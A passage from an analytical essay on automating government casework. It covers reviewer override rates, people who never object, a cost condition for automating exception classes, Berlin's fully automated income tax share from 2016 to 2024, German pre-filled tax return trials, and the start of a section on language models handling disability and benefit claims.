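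The rate at which reviewers overrule the software is easy to misread. Some official guidance warns that if reviewers agree with an algorithm too often, the decision should count as fully automated. But suppose the software makes 1,000 proposals, of which 100 are wrong, and two reviewers each overrule 10% of them. A perfect reviewer overrules the 100 wrong proposals and leaves no errors. A reviewer who picks 100 at random will, on average, correct 10 errors and spoil 90 good proposals, which leaves 180 errors. If only 1% of the proposals were wrong, a perfect reviewer would agree with the software 99% of the time and would look like someone who approves proposals without checking them.

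Reviewers can also overrule a tool unfairly. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes a risk tool meant to reform bail in Kentucky. Judges ignored its lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. Racial disparities in release grew, and the total number of releases did not rise.

A better test is whether reviewers catch and overrule known errors. Spatola wants agencies to check this after staff have used a system repeatedly. Agencies could mix a few files with known mistakes into the queue and remove them before they affect anyone. Bainbridge warned against artificially making a computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it, but a handful of planted files among several hundred would probably do little damage to trust.

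### The objections that never arrive

A reviewer can't help someone whose case never reaches the queue. Only 6% of defendants in Los Angeles debt cases respond to the lawsuit. The audit by Worledge and colleagues is valuable because it covers people who didn't respond. Of the 188 default judgments it examined, 4% should never have been granted and 10% were for too much money. In 32%, the creditor should have had to correct its papers first. Many errors can go unchallenged when people don't respond, as the false-notice arithmetic for automatic enforcement suggested.

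Low response rates can mean different things. Dutch vehicle keepers appeal just over 6% of their traffic fines, almost the same as the share of debt defendants who respond in Los Angeles. But many keepers presumably recognise the offence and pay, while a debt defendant who doesn't respond may lose part of their wages to a claim nobody has tested. Few people may request relief even when it is likely to be granted, as with the about 760 requests to waive Dutch traffic surcharges.

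Some people never object because they don't understand the decision. Shorey describes algorithms in Idaho and Arkansas that drastically cut disabled people's hours of home care without explanation. Courts ruled the programmes illegal, but even the people who sued had very little idea how the software reached its results. An automatic translation that confuses "fired" with "laid off" can also affect an unemployment claim, and an official who doesn't speak the claimant's language won't notice the mistake.

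Others understand the decision but can't get it changed. Applicants in Indiana had to enter their details online or by telephone, arrange an interview and fax in their documents, and they could drop out at any step. Green notes that a right to human review helps only after the harm has begun, and that many people lack the means or knowledge to use it. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) examined a Dutch city's software for welfare claims, where a caseworker makes the final decision. They held workshops and interviews with eight people from the city, ombudsmen's offices and civil society groups, and identified the inability to contest a wrong decision as a hazard that the city's public algorithm register didn't reveal.

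If an agency wrongly refused 1,000 people, and 70% of them understood the letter, half of those reached an official, and 60% of those saw the objection through, only 210 cases would enter the exception queue. The other 790 would probably include many of the people who most needed help, since paperwork is hardest for those who are already disadvantaged.

If the agency improved its telephone service so that 75% of those who understand the letter reached an official, objections would rise from 210 to 315. Its exception queue would grow and its fully automated share would fall, even though it had made no more mistakes than before.

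## When it pays to automate another kind of exception

An agency with a long exception queue can hire more officials or pay programmers to write software that handles one more kind of case. The cheaper option depends largely on how often that kind of case occurs.

### How many cases a rule needs

Lawmakers faced this choice long before programmers did. A legislature can tell drivers to keep to a safe speed, which is a standard, or to stay under 50 km/h, which is a rule. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of the two. Rules usually take more work to create, because someone has to settle the details in advance. Standards take more work to apply, because drivers have to figure out what the law requires and a judge may have to do so again afterwards. A rule is written once and saves effort in every later case it covers, so it makes sense to write rules for common situations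 and leave rare ones to judgement.

Kaplow treats the level of detail as a separate question, since a rule can be crude or detailed. Automating another kind of exception usually makes a rule more detailed. The Dutch child benefit agency could write code for births in Belgium, then Turkey, then Peru, but at some point the next country would not be worth the programmers' time.

A simple condition gives that point. Call a group of cases that the same code can handle a class. Automating the class pays if

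nT(h − m − e) > F

where

- n is the number of cases in the class each year,
- T is the number of years before the law changes and the code has to be rewritten,
- h is what it costs an official to handle a case,
- m is what it costs the machine,
- e is the cost per case of the additional errors that the machine makes, and
- F is the cost of building the software and keeping it running for those years.

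Suppose h is €40, the price of a review in the visa example, while m is €0.50 and e is €4.50. Each automated case then saves €35. If the law stays the same for five years, the agency saves €175 for every case it receives annually. Automating the class therefore breaks even at 2,000 cases a year if F is €350,000, and at 200 if F is €35,000.

If the law changes often, a class of exceptions that looks large enough to automate may not be worth automating. If the code lasts one year instead of five and still costs €350,000, the class needs 10,000 cases to justify the expense. The rare vocational courses in Dutch child benefit don't qualify because there are few claims and the list of courses changes every year.

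A high error cost is worse, because no number of cases can make up for it. Once e passes €39.50 in the example, the agency loses money on each case it automates. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026) works through a design with this problem. Automation saves $2.00 a case, but human review of the output costs $1.80 and the remaining mistakes cost $0.30, so each case loses $0.10. At 600 cases a day the loss is $21,900 a year, and a busier system would lose more. If the review cost $1.50, the same system would gain $43,800 a year.

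*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) proposes a similar test for every task in an organisation. AI takes over a task when it costs less than the best available person, after adding a penalty for risk. Even when AI costs less, people can keep a task if an outside constraint, such as a law, requires them to do it.

### What cheaper software leaves behind

The condition applies to one class at a time, so how much of an agency's work it covers depends on how the cases are spread across the classes. Suppose there are 10,000 classes, and the k-th largest has 100,000/k cases a year. The largest has 100,000 cases, the second largest 50,000 and the smallest ten, for a total of almost 980,000.

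| Cost of software per class | Cases needed per year | Classes automated | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| €350,000 | 2,000 | 50 | 46% |
| €35,000 | 200 | 500 | 69% |
| €3,500 | 20 | 5,000 | 93% |

A tenfold fall in the cost of software per class, from €350,000 to €35,000, raises coverage from about 46% to 69% and leaves nearly a third of the cases with people. The agency's total spending on software stays at €17.5 million because it now pays for 500 classes instead of 50. The next tenfold fall adds about 23 more percentage points, but the agency has to build and maintain software for another 4,500 classes.

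The result depends heavily on the assumed distribution of cases. If the same cases were spread evenly, each class would have about 98 a year. No class would be worth automating at €350,000 or €35,000, but all of them would be once the cost fell to about €17,000. The agency would go years without automating any class, then automate all of them almost at once.

Real public workflows differ greatly in how many cases follow the same sequence of steps. *Navigating Process Mining* (2024) examines 150,370 traffic fines from an Italian municipality, which followed 231 different sequences. One sequence accounts for 56,482 fines, or about 38% (the paper prints 2.8%, which must be a slip). Building permit cases rarely share a sequence. In the data used by *Business Process Variant Analysis based on Mutual Fingerprints of Event Logs* (2019), one Dutch municipality handled 1,199 permit cases in 1,170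 different ways, and another handled 831 in 828.

These figures count sequences of steps, so they measure classes only roughly. Two permit files can go through different steps and still raise the same legal question, and two fines can go through the same steps even though only one driver has a good excuse. Still, an agency that issues building permits can't assume that a few standard sequences will cover most of its work.

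The cost of software has fallen before, with robotic process automation. It uses software robots to operate existing programs through the screen, as a clerk would, so the agency doesn't have to replace those programs. According to van der Aalst, in *Process Mining and RPA*, this is cheaper than traditional automation and makes it worthwhile to automate routine work that would normally cost too much to automate.

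But accuracy gets more expensive as it improves. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) models a firm that chooses how accurate its AI should be, not just whether to automate. More data and larger models improve performance predictably but by less and less, so going from good to nearly perfect can cost many times as much as getting to good. The firm therefore often does best to settle for less accurate AI and have people do the rest of the work.

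Suppose a class has 1,000 cases a year. Software that can finish 90% of them costs €35,000, and software that can finish 99% costs €350,000. At €175 a case, the cheaper version saves €157,500 over the five years. The more expensive version saves only €15,750 more but costs an extra €315,000. The agency should buy the cheaper version and keep an official for the other 100 cases, provided the software can identify them.

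Li and colleagues tested their model on 420 visual tasks that computer vision might take over. For a single firm, automation was worth the cost for tasks that account for about 11% of the wages spent on such work, and most of the saving came from partial automation. They think partial automation is often permanent, not just a stage on the way to full automation. Their estimates cover American firms and one kind of AI, so we can infer little about benefit claims from the 11%, but the reasoning about accuracy probably still applies.

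The share rises sharply in their model when many firms use the same system, because they split the development cost. Public agencies can also split it. If ten regional offices apply the same law and have 200 cases each, together they have the 2,000 cases that justify software costing €350,000.

Classes within one agency can share costs as well. Suppose ten classes of 500 cases a year all need the same €320,000 connection to a foreign population register, plus €30,000 of code for each class. Automating one class alone would save €87,500 over five years and cost €350,000, so a manager who considered them one by one would reject all ten. Automating all ten together would save €875,000 and cost €620,000. An agency may therefore leave a class to people for years and then automate it together with nine others.

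Economists have found similar effects within a single job. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) shows that automating one task changes the return to automating the others, so firms may have to adopt several tools at once even when the technology improves gradually. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI is more likely to carry out a step in a workflow when it also carries out the neighbouring steps. An awkward step between two automated ones may therefore be a better candidate for automation than its volume alone suggests.

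### Passing hard cases upward

So far we have counted only the €40 an official costs, but officials also differ in what they know. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, explains why organisations put people in layers. Workers learn to solve the most common or easiest problems and pass the unusual ones to specialists. Layers make sense when it is hard to tell in advance who can solve a problem. If triage software could recognise every kind of case on arrival, it could send each one straight to the right specialist, and there would be less need for layers.

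*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) adds AI to a model of this kind. Each person has a level of knowledge between 0 and 1 and can solve any problem below that level. A worker who gets stuck can ask a more knowledgeable solver, which takes some of the solver's time. For example, if workers can solve 80% of their cases, and answering a question takes half as long as handling a case, one solver can support ten workers, or twenty if workers can solve 90%.

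The effects depend on which problems the AI can solve. When it can solve about the same problems as the workers, it takes over routine work, and some of the more knowledgeable workers become solvers. The best solvers switch to the problems the AI can't solve, so the people still doing routine work get help from less knowledgeable solvers than before and become less productive.

When the AI can answer the same hard questions as the solvers, it does so cheaply, and the least knowledgeable solvers go back to routine work. In a benefits office, this could mean that software works out how a difficult rule applies while a person collects the documents and talks to the applicant. The usual expectation, that machines take over routine work and people keep the hard cases, holds only if the specialists can answer harder questions than the machines can.

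Ide and Talamàs also consider AI that may only give advice. Total output is lower than when AI can act by itself, but the least knowledgeable people gain more, because the AI helps them without competing for their work.

These results assume a market in which there is always more work to do, but a benefits office can't find more claimants just by working faster. An extension of the model in which computing power exceeds the available work fits such an office better. In that version, everyone who knows less than the AI loses their job, and the most knowledgeable people handle what the AI can't. Public pay scales and rules about who may sign a decision would slow this change. Ide and Talamàs also have only anecdotes from banking and law to support the shifts between roles.

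*The Turing Valley* (2024) describes problems that require two kinds of knowledge, where a person may have more of one kind and the AI more of the other. Neither ranks above the other, and together they can solve problems that they couldn't solve separately. The social workers and the risk score in the Colorado child protection trial seem to have complemented each other in this way.

### The last human step

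The remaining human work can account for most of the cost. In the example with software at €35,000 a class, people handle about 300,000 of the 980,000 cases, or 31%. At €40 each, those cases cost €12 million a year, compared with €3.5 million for the software and about €0.3 million for running it. Human work therefore makes up about three-quarters of the agency's spending. If the remaining cases are hard ones that cost €120 each, its share is about 90%.

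Human review can also account for most of the cost of a single case. *Email as the Interface to Generative AI Models* (2025) describes a system that fills in administrative forms. Completing a form by hand takes about 15 minutes and costs €4.81. The system takes 7.8 seconds and uses at most €0.10 of computing, but a person then spends five minutes checking the result, which costs €1.60. This cuts the total cost by about 65%, to €1.70. The check makes up 94% of that, so cheaper computing would save at most another €0.10 per form.

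Dropping the check is the obvious next saving, but it would increase e as well as reduce m, because the system still leaves some fields blank and gets others wrong. An agency will be tempted to drop it anyway if it can measure the €1.60 precisely but can only guess at the cost of the mistakes.

Economists call such steps weak links. In Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, production consists of many tasks that can't easily replace one another, so unlimited output on most of them still leaves total output limited by the rest. A special case of their formula with two tasks is

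output = 1 / (1/a + 1/b)

where a and b are the amounts of each task that get done. If both are 100, output is 50. Make the software's task ten times as productive and output rises to about 91. Make it infinitely productive and output reaches only 100, the limit set by the human task.

Jones and Tonetti use this model to explain the growth of the American economy. They estimate that if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did, 87% of the productivity growth in private business between 1950 and 2023 would have been lost. They call the paper preliminary, and the estimate rests partly on asking an AI research tool which tasks firms automated in which year. Still, it supports the idea that automating new tasks matters more than speeding up those already automated. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that the large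 gains will come only once the vast majority of the weak links are gone.

For a benefits office, this makes the remaining exceptions the most attractive target for further automation. Under the earlier assumptions, automating a case that costs €120 by hand saves €115, so software costing €35,000 pays for itself at about 61 cases of that kind a year instead of 200. But hard cases also cost more to automate, and if the saving and the software cost both triple, the threshold stays close to 200.

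Weak links can also make the human work more valuable. Gans points out in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that a lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents can give more care to strategy. An official with fewer routine files could likewise spend longer on each difficult one, unless the agency cuts staff hours to match.

### Whose costs count

The condition describes an agency that weighs every cost over the software's whole life. Real agencies have annual budgets, and they often automate because they have been told to manage with less money. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) notes that the US Department of Homeland Security promoted pilot projects with language models as a way to improve public services with fewer resources. The Canadian government used similar language when it announced a partnership with the AI developer Cohere. Such announcements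 show what governments hope for, but they aren't evidence that the projects saved money.

If an agency requires software to pay for itself within a year, a class of exceptions needs 10,000 cases a year, instead of 2,000, to justify automation, and coverage in the example falls from 46% to 30%. The agency may also find it hard to turn the time saved into lower spending. Officials handling 2,000 cases at €40 each cost it €80,000 a year, perhaps the cost of one post. But if those cases are spread over twenty offices, automating them frees only a few hours a week in each, and the agency still pays the same salaries.

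A government can also cut staff before it automates. The agency then has no official to handle the case at €40, so it has to choose between software and a growing backlog. It may automate classes of exception that fail the condition, because the condition's alternative, handling by an official, no longer exists.

The larger problem is that much of the cost of errors never appears in the agency's accounts. Suppose, as in the visa example, that a wrong refusal does €10,000 of harm, and that software wrongly refuses one more person in every 200 than officials do. The true value of e is then €50, more than the €39.50 that automation saves, so no class would be worth automating, however large.

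But if the agency bears only €900 of the €10,000, for example in handling objections, its own e is €4.50, and it automates any class of more than 2,000 cases a year. At exactly 2,000 cases the agency breaks even, while over five years the people it wrongly refuses bear €455,000 of harm that it didn't count.

Courts can make agencies pay some of the cost of wrong automated decisions, but most people who receive such a decision never sue. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) lists challenges to automated benefit decisions and notes $2.4 billion beside Robodebt. A challenge to Indiana's automated welfare system failed, and several other cases are still open. Payment also tends to come late. The MiDAS settlement took almost nine years, so a manager planning five years ahead would not have included it.

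Ignoring citizens' costs can also lead an agency to automate too little. Kaplow counts what it costs people to find out how the law applies to them, and a clear rule with an immediate answer saves them that trouble. If an automatic decision saves each applicant waiting time worth €60, the total saving per case is €95, and a class would be worth automating at about 740 cases a year instead of 2,000. The agency gains nothing from the shorter wait, so it leaves classes between those two sizes to officials. I expect this mistake mostly in benefits and permits, where an automatic approval helps the applicant. In enforcement, I expect agencies to automate too much, because the person who bears the error didn't ask for a decision.

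### Cheaper enforcement brings more exceptions

The condition holds the number of cases fixed. Gans notes that when a service becomes cheaper or better, more people may use it, including some who previously went without. In a benefits office, that would be good because more of the people entitled to help would get it, but some would have unusual circumstances and join the exception queue.

In enforcement, the agency decides how many cases to open. Robodebt raised the number of reviews from about 20,000 a year to about 230,000. If software had finished 90% of those on its own, officials would still have had about 23,000 left to do, more than the department's total before automation.

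Growth in volume also brings more classes over the threshold. Suppose every class in the example becomes ten times as large while software still costs €350,000. A class that used to have 200 cases now has 2,000, so the agency automates 500 classes instead of 50, and the fully automated share of cases rises from 46% to 69%. But the total also grows from 980,000 cases to 9.8 million, so the number left for people rises from about 530,000 to about 3 million.

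The agency is unlikely to hire officials for 3 million cases. It can leave people waiting, give each case less time, or make it harder to get into the queue. All three reduce its spending but shift the burden to the people concerned.

Larger volumes can also make the savings look better than they are. If an agency automates 230,000 reviews a year, at €40 each, but officials would have carried out only 20,000 of them, it saves at most €800,000 in officials' time, not the €9.2 million it might claim by counting every review. The other 210,000 reviews are new, so they have to be justified by the debts or breaches they correctly identify, after subtracting the harm to people who did nothing wrong and the cost of hearing objections.

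## Income tax in Berlin, 2016 to 2024: how fast the exceptions shrank

A cost model can help an agency choose which exceptions to automate, but it can't show how fast the agency will automate them. That requires data collected over many years, which agencies seldom publish. Berlin's finance department released such data for income tax in 2025, in reply to Schlüsselburg's *Wie holen wir die mehr als 800 Millionen Euro echte Steuerschulden rein* (2025), a written question from a member of the city's parliament. The share of income tax cases that software completed without an official rose from about 4% in 2016 to about 25% in 2024.

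### From tax return to assessment

Germany's 16 states run the tax offices, but they share much of their software. A federal law of July 2016 modernised tax procedure. According to Schlüsselburg's question, lawmakers wanted software to process returns on its own because the offices were running short of staff.

Employers, pension funds and insurers have sent tax offices their data for many years, according to *Steuerbescheid als Vorschlag* from the tax guide Steuertipps. When a teacher files her return electronically, the software can therefore compare her entries with their reports. The risk-management system then applies its rules, which might, for example, let through a claim for €300 of teaching materials but stop one for €3,000. If nothing in the return needs an official's attention, the software calculates the tax and issues the assessment. Otherwise the case goes to an official.

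The Fiscal Code, Germany's general law on tax procedure, allows automatic assessment unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. Baden-Württemberg's finance ministry explains this rule in its reply to a motion by Hoffmann and Weber (2026), *Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Steuerverwaltung*. Taxpayers can supply such a reason by writing in a free-text field on the return. The code also requires tax offices to examine a random selection of returns in full, and it restricts publication of the risk rules, so taxpayers can't find out which amounts would attract attention.

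When a return is referred to an official, the official may need to check only particular points, according to the *Bilanz der Thüringer Finanzämter 2025* from the finance ministry of Thuringia, a state in eastern Germany. If software settles 19 entries on a return and an official settles the twentieth, the whole return still counts as an exception. The fully automated share therefore understates how much of the work software does.

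### Nine years of figures

| Year | Fully automated | Change in percentage points | Left for officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 4.35% | | 95.65% |
| 2017 | 7.54% | +3.19 | 92.46% |
| 2018 | 11.03% | +3.49 | 88.97% |
| 2019 | 12.37% | +1.34 | 87.63% |
| 2020 | 14.76% | +2.39 | 85.24% |
| 2021 | 17.28% | +2.52 | 82.72% |
| 2022 | 20.23% | +2.95 | 79.77% |
| 2023 | 21.37% | +1.14 | 78.63% |
| 2024 | 25.34% | +3.97 | 74.66% |

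The automated share grew almost sixfold, while the share left for officials fell by only about a fifth. The second figure better reflects the work in a tax office. Officials in Berlin still handled three-quarters of all cases, so "exceptions" is an odd word for what they handled.

Officials' working time has probably fallen by less than a fifth, because software tends to handle the easy returns first. If those returns used to take half as long as the average one, automating them has saved officials about 11% of their time since 2016.

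The share rose in each of the 17 district offices in every year. The largest increase was in 2024, when it rose by at least 2.5 points in every office. A change in every office at once probably has a common cause, such as new software, different risk rules or simpler returns, but these figures are not enough to identify which.

### Zehlendorf and Marzahn-Hellersdorf

The share of cases completed by software still varies widely between district offices. In 2024 it was 19.78% in Zehlendorf, in the south-west of the city, and 32.92% in Marzahn-Hellersdorf, in the east. Marzahn-Hellersdorf had already passed 19.78% between 2019 and 2020. The same four offices had the highest shares in 2016 and 2024, in the same order, and Zehlendorf ranked last of the 17 in both years.

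Differences between taxpayers are a more plausible explanation for this than the software, because Berlin introduces each new program in all its tax offices at about the same time. An employee's return consists mostly of figures the employer has already sent to the office, whereas a landlord or shopkeeper reports income and costs that nobody else has sent in.

Figures from Thuringia support the hypothesis. Software there completed about 38% of employees' cases in 2025, but only 12% of those involving business, self-employment, farming or rent. If those rates applied in Berlin, employees would have to make up about 30% of the cases in Zehlendorf and 80% in Marzahn-Hellersdorf to account for the whole gap. That seems a very large difference between two districts of one city, so the type of taxpayer may explain only part of the gap. The rest may come from more complicated returns among employees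 themselves or from the way each office works. Berlin doesn't break down its figures by type of taxpayer, so it's unclear how much of the gap the mix of taxpayers explains.

An eighteenth office, Berlin International, first appears in the figures in 2024, with a share of 0.31%. Its name suggests that it handles taxpayers with foreign connections, who are also among the exceptions in Dutch, Austrian and Bavarian procedures. If it took over these cases from the district offices, some of those offices' improvement in 2024 came from passing on their hardest cases. Such a transfer would not have raised the citywide figure, which includes the new office.

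### When software might complete half the cases

The nine values support very different forecasts, depending on the curve. A straight line assumes that the share rises by the same number of points every year. A logistic curve is S-shaped and follows the equation

growth per year = r × p × (1 − p/K)

where p is the automated share, K is the ceiling it can't exceed, and r sets the pace. Growth starts slowly, is fastest when p is half of K, and slows again near the ceiling. This could suit automation if each connection to another database makes the next class of cases cheaper to automate, until only awkward ones remain.

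| Assumption | Software completes half of all cases |
|---|---|
| Straight line, about 2.5 points a year | 2033 or 2034 |
| Exceptions shrink by about 3% a year | 2037 or 2038 |
| Logistic curve, ceiling of 100%, fitted to all nine years | 2028 |
| Logistic curve, ceiling of 100%, fitted to 2018–2024 | 2030 |
| Logistic curve, ceiling of 40% | Never |

The straight line fits the nine values best so far, with an average error of about 0.4 points, compared with about 1.4 for the logistic curve that reaches half in 2028. That curve also implies growth of more than four points a year from 2024 onwards, which Berlin has not yet reached in any year.

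The figures so far can't establish where the ceiling is, however well a curve fits them. The curve with a ceiling of 40% misses them by only about 0.8 points, and if it is right, officials will keep most income tax cases permanently. The next few figures should narrow the choice, since for 2026 the straight line gives about 30% and the fast logistic curve about 38%.

All these forecasts also assume that the forces behind the past figures will continue. The exceptions could shrink faster with a new kind of software, or more slowly if lawmakers intervene.

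### New tax laws, new exceptions

Schlüsselburg asked which tax laws since 2016 had created more manual work. Berlin's finance department named 26 and said these were only some of the important ones. Germany has introduced, for example, tax relief for energy-saving renovations, a new way to write off residential buildings, and a reduction that evens out the fluctuating profits of farmers and foresters. Officials have to check the new claims that taxpayers make under each of these rules. In some cases, the extra work created by the 26 laws was temporary.

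Many of the 26 laws concern companies or value-added tax, so they can't have affected the income tax series directly. An extreme example is the global minimum tax for large corporate groups, which began without any machine process, although no cases had reached Berlin's tax offices by September 2025.

The department says that for nine of the laws, at least part of the extra work concerns few cases. Such small classes are poor candidates for automation under the cost condition, even though a single case can take a lot of time to check, as with a rule against certain cross-border tax arrangements.

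The department explains that governments accept the manual work because they may be under pressure to carry out a European directive, stop an abuse or provide tax relief before the software is ready. It cites trade on online marketplaces as a case where the software later caught up. A law against tax evasion in internet sales required tax offices to issue paper certificates to online sellers, especially those based outside the EU, who then showed them to the marketplace. This task ended on 1 July 2021, when a new provision in the value-added tax law took effect.

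Lawmakers did much of what the department calls digitisation by replacing the requirement that had created the paperwork. As a result, nobody had to write software that issued certificates as an official would. This is the clearest case here of removing an exception by rewriting the rule, and the same legislature had created the exception.

New laws also slow automation indirectly, because programmers have to update the existing software after every change and can't work on raising the automated share while they do so. Even so, according to the department, automation has advanced so far that no change in the law now produces cases that people must handle entirely by hand.

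The states and the federal government develop tax software together in a project called KONSENS, which had a budget of €312 million for 2024. Upkeep of existing software took €81.5 million, or 26%, while regular development and a special fund for modernisation received €149.5 million between them. It's impossible to say how many points Berlin's series lost this way, because not all upkeep results from new laws, the money covers every kind of tax, and the finance department doesn't measure the effect of individual laws.

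Berlin can do little to speed up the project because it uses programs that other states write. Its main assessment software comes from Bavaria. In its *Bericht nach § 99 der Bundeshaushaltsordnung über Maßnahmen zur Stärkung der Einnahmenbasis* (2025), Germany's federal audit office, the Bundesrechnungshof, reports continuing delays. Berlin has also yet to introduce some finished programs, including one that analyses the fully automated share, because staff have more urgent work.

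### Automation with and without AI

None of the growth described so far requires AI. In November 2025 Baden-Württemberg's finance minister said that 18% of income tax returns were processed automatically, and Hoffmann and Weber understood him to mean that AI had processed them. They asked which system was used and how it protected taxpayers' data. The ministry replied that the 18% was the ordinary fully automated share for 2025 and did not involve AI. Staff used AI only for tasks such as research, and for summarising or translating public information.

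Berlin had passed 18% by 2022. Baden-Württemberg may have more complicated tax returns or stricter risk rules, so the comparison alone doesn't show that its offices work less well.

North Rhine-Westphalia is the first state to add AI to the assessment procedure. Its finance administration developed a module that complements the risk-management system (PwC Deutschland, *North Rhine-Westphalia*, 2025). Four tax offices began using it in May 2025, and four more joined in October. The state planned to use it statewide from spring 2026 (Gestaltende Steuerberatung, *Nordrhein-Westfalen weitet Pilotprojekt aus*, 2026). It is also developing the module for the other states through KONSENS, so the module could reach Berlin.

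The AI module uses patterns in tax returns to estimate which ones need no examination, mainly simple returns from employees. This lets the state accept more returns automatically, which should leave officials more time for complicated ones. The module doesn't decide whether a disputed deduction is lawful.

A higher automated share can be an improvement if the old rules stopped many harmless returns. Suppose a rule refers every claim above €1,000 to an official, and officials accept 95% of those claims unchanged. A model that picks out the harmless claims could save most of that work without losing much tax. But a model that simply clears more returns would raise the automated share just as much and miss the 5% that officials would have changed.

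Measured results would show which of these two possibilities is right, but none seem to be public. The announcements promise faster and more accurate processing but give no error rates, and no automated share for the pilot offices before and after the change. Even a clear rise in that share would have to be compared with other offices, because Berlin's share rose by almost four points in 2024 without any such module.

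The draft Annual Tax Act 2026 would let tax offices train AI on real taxpayers' data, which they would have to delete within a year, according to heise online's *Tax Office 2.0*. A model trained mainly on past examinations could miss the same kinds of errors as the rules that selected those cases.

### When the office prepares the return

Five states are testing a more radical change, in which taxpayers don't file a return. The tax office in Kassel, Hesse, tried it first, for income from 2024. It calculated the tax from data it already had and sent people a proposed assessment. About 75% consented, according to Hessisches Ministerium der Finanzen's *Pressekonferenz zum OFD-Jahresbericht 2025* (2026).

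The 75% partly reflects silence, including from people who never opened the letter. People had four weeks to look at the proposal, and anyone who didn't reply received the assessment automatically, as Volksstimme's *Amt macht die Steuererklärung* reports. *Die Steuer macht das Amt* (2026), a motion by the CDU-Fraktion in der Bremischen Bürgerschaft, says they were all people who had to file a return and had missed the deadline. The CDU, in opposition in Bremen, wants the state to copy the scheme, so it had no reason to play down the result. The 75% therefore can't predict how many punctual taxpayers would accept such an offer.

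In 2026 Hesse extended the trial together with Hamburg, Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania, Schleswig-Holstein and Thuringia. Steuertipps explains that the offer is for people whose only income is a wage or a pension, who have no tax adviser and who haven't yet filed for the year. About 10% of employees' and pensioners' cases qualify. Silence no longer counts as agreement, so people who qualify have to either consent or file their own return by 31 July.

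The published numbers don't yet allow a proper assessment. Steuertipps expects up to 500,000 proposals in the five states, while Moschinski (2026) writes in *Ämter übernehmen die Steuererklärung* that about a million taxpayers nationwide are meant to benefit. Moschinski also reports that about 45,000 people in Schleswig-Holstein had left their return to the tax office by July, but we can't calculate the acceptance rate without knowing how many proposals were sent there.

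For a pensioner with nothing to deduct, the proposal saves an hour of paperwork and costs nothing. It resembles the Dutch double child benefit, which the agency began paying automatically once it had the information to decide. But the tax office doesn't know about donations, medical costs, training, payments to tradespeople or work expenses above the standard allowance. Someone with €1,000 of unclaimed deductions and a marginal tax rate of 30% would lose €300 by signing the proposal.

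An otherwise normal return can become an exception when the taxpayer claims something unusual. With a proposal, the taxpayer may never make that claim, so the office receives an easy case instead of a doubtful one. The software hasn't resolved whether the expense was deductible, because the taxpayer never raised the question and may not have noticed it.

Baden-Württemberg and Bavaria planned to introduce a rival scheme, an app called okELSTER, in summer 2026, according to Haufe's *Digitale Steuererklärung wird mit "okELSTER" einfacher* (2026). Like the five-state trial, it offers a return based on known data, but people can correct it or add missing items in the app before they send it. In the trial, anyone who wants to add a donation has to start an ordinary return. Comparing the two schemes could help show whether that extra effort makes people give up small deductions.

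### What the share doesn't measure

Berlin's series contains no error rate. Per 100,000 returns, software completed 4,350 on its own in 2016 and 25,340 in 2024. If 2% of its assessments had been wrong in both years, the number of wrong assessments that no official had seen would have risen from 87 to about 507. Officials make mistakes too, so total errors might still have fallen, but the automated share alone can't show whether they did.

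Objections would reveal only some of these errors, because taxpayers have an incentive to keep quiet when their assessment is too low. Thuringia's tax offices received 101,755 objections in 2025, but the published total covers all kinds of tax decisions and doesn't separate automatic assessments from those an official handled.

A higher share of automated cases does not guarantee a faster answer either. In Thuringia, employees waited an average of 41.4 days for their assessment in 2025, 5.9 days longer than the year before, even though software completed more than a third of their cases. The ministry blames changed filing deadlines, which made many returns arrive at once. The average may combine much shorter waits for fully automated returns with much longer waits for those in the exception queue.

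The series also does not show how Berlin's exceptions disappeared. Officials can have fewer questions to ask because employers and insurers supply better data, or because a looser risk rule lets cases through without those questions being asked. Either change raises the share of cases accepted as routine by the same amount. The random examinations that the Fiscal Code requires could help distinguish the two causes if the offices published how often officials reached a different result from the software each year.

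## AI systems that handle the exceptions

Berlin's tax software can check a wage against the employer's figure, but a written explanation goes to an official. Language models can at least read the explanation. Agencies have started to try them on cases that earlier software couldn't handle, usually to help the official who decides, though some governments now want AI to make decisions as well.

### Why these cases stopped older software

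Disability claims in the United States involve most of these difficulties. Examiners at the Social Security Administration (SSA) weigh test results, doctors' opinions, records from several years, the claimant's own account and reports from other people, according to the agency's slides in the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Medical Record* (2026). Much of this is free text. An older program could store the documents, but it couldn't detect that a doctor's letter contradicted a scan or interpret a gap in the file. If there is no hospital record for 2024, the claimant may have had no treatment that year, or the hospital may not have replied.

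The legal terms are often open to interpretation too. One way for a child to qualify is to have a "marked" limitation in two areas of life, such as learning or moving about, or an "extreme" limitation in one. The SSA explains "marked" as "seriously limited" and "extreme" as "very seriously limited". Applying those phrases still takes judgement, so a programmer can't derive a threshold from them.

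Rare combinations of facts are a problem even when every fact is clear. Twenty yes-or-no facts can combine in more than a million ways, and nobody will write a rule for each. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes a decision tree used by the SSA's appeals body that covers a surprisingly large number of decision types, about 2,000. But a person still had to read the file and answer the questions in the tree.

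### Two payslips for March

Suppose a woman claims a monthly supplement for people who earn less than €1,700. She sends two payslips for March from the same employer, one for €1,450 and one for €1,850. A program with a single field for March income would either stop or accept whichever figure someone typed in.

A language model can extract the employer, the month, the date of issue and each item of pay from both payslips. A comparison may show that the second was issued a week later and has an extra line for €400 of arrears. Most likely, the employer corrected the first payslip. But she could also have forged one of them, and the model can't rule that out by reading more closely.

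An AI agent could look up what the employer reported to the tax office and write to the employer to ask which months the arrears belong to. Suppose the employer replies that €200 belongs to January and €200 to February, when her ordinary pay was also €1,450.

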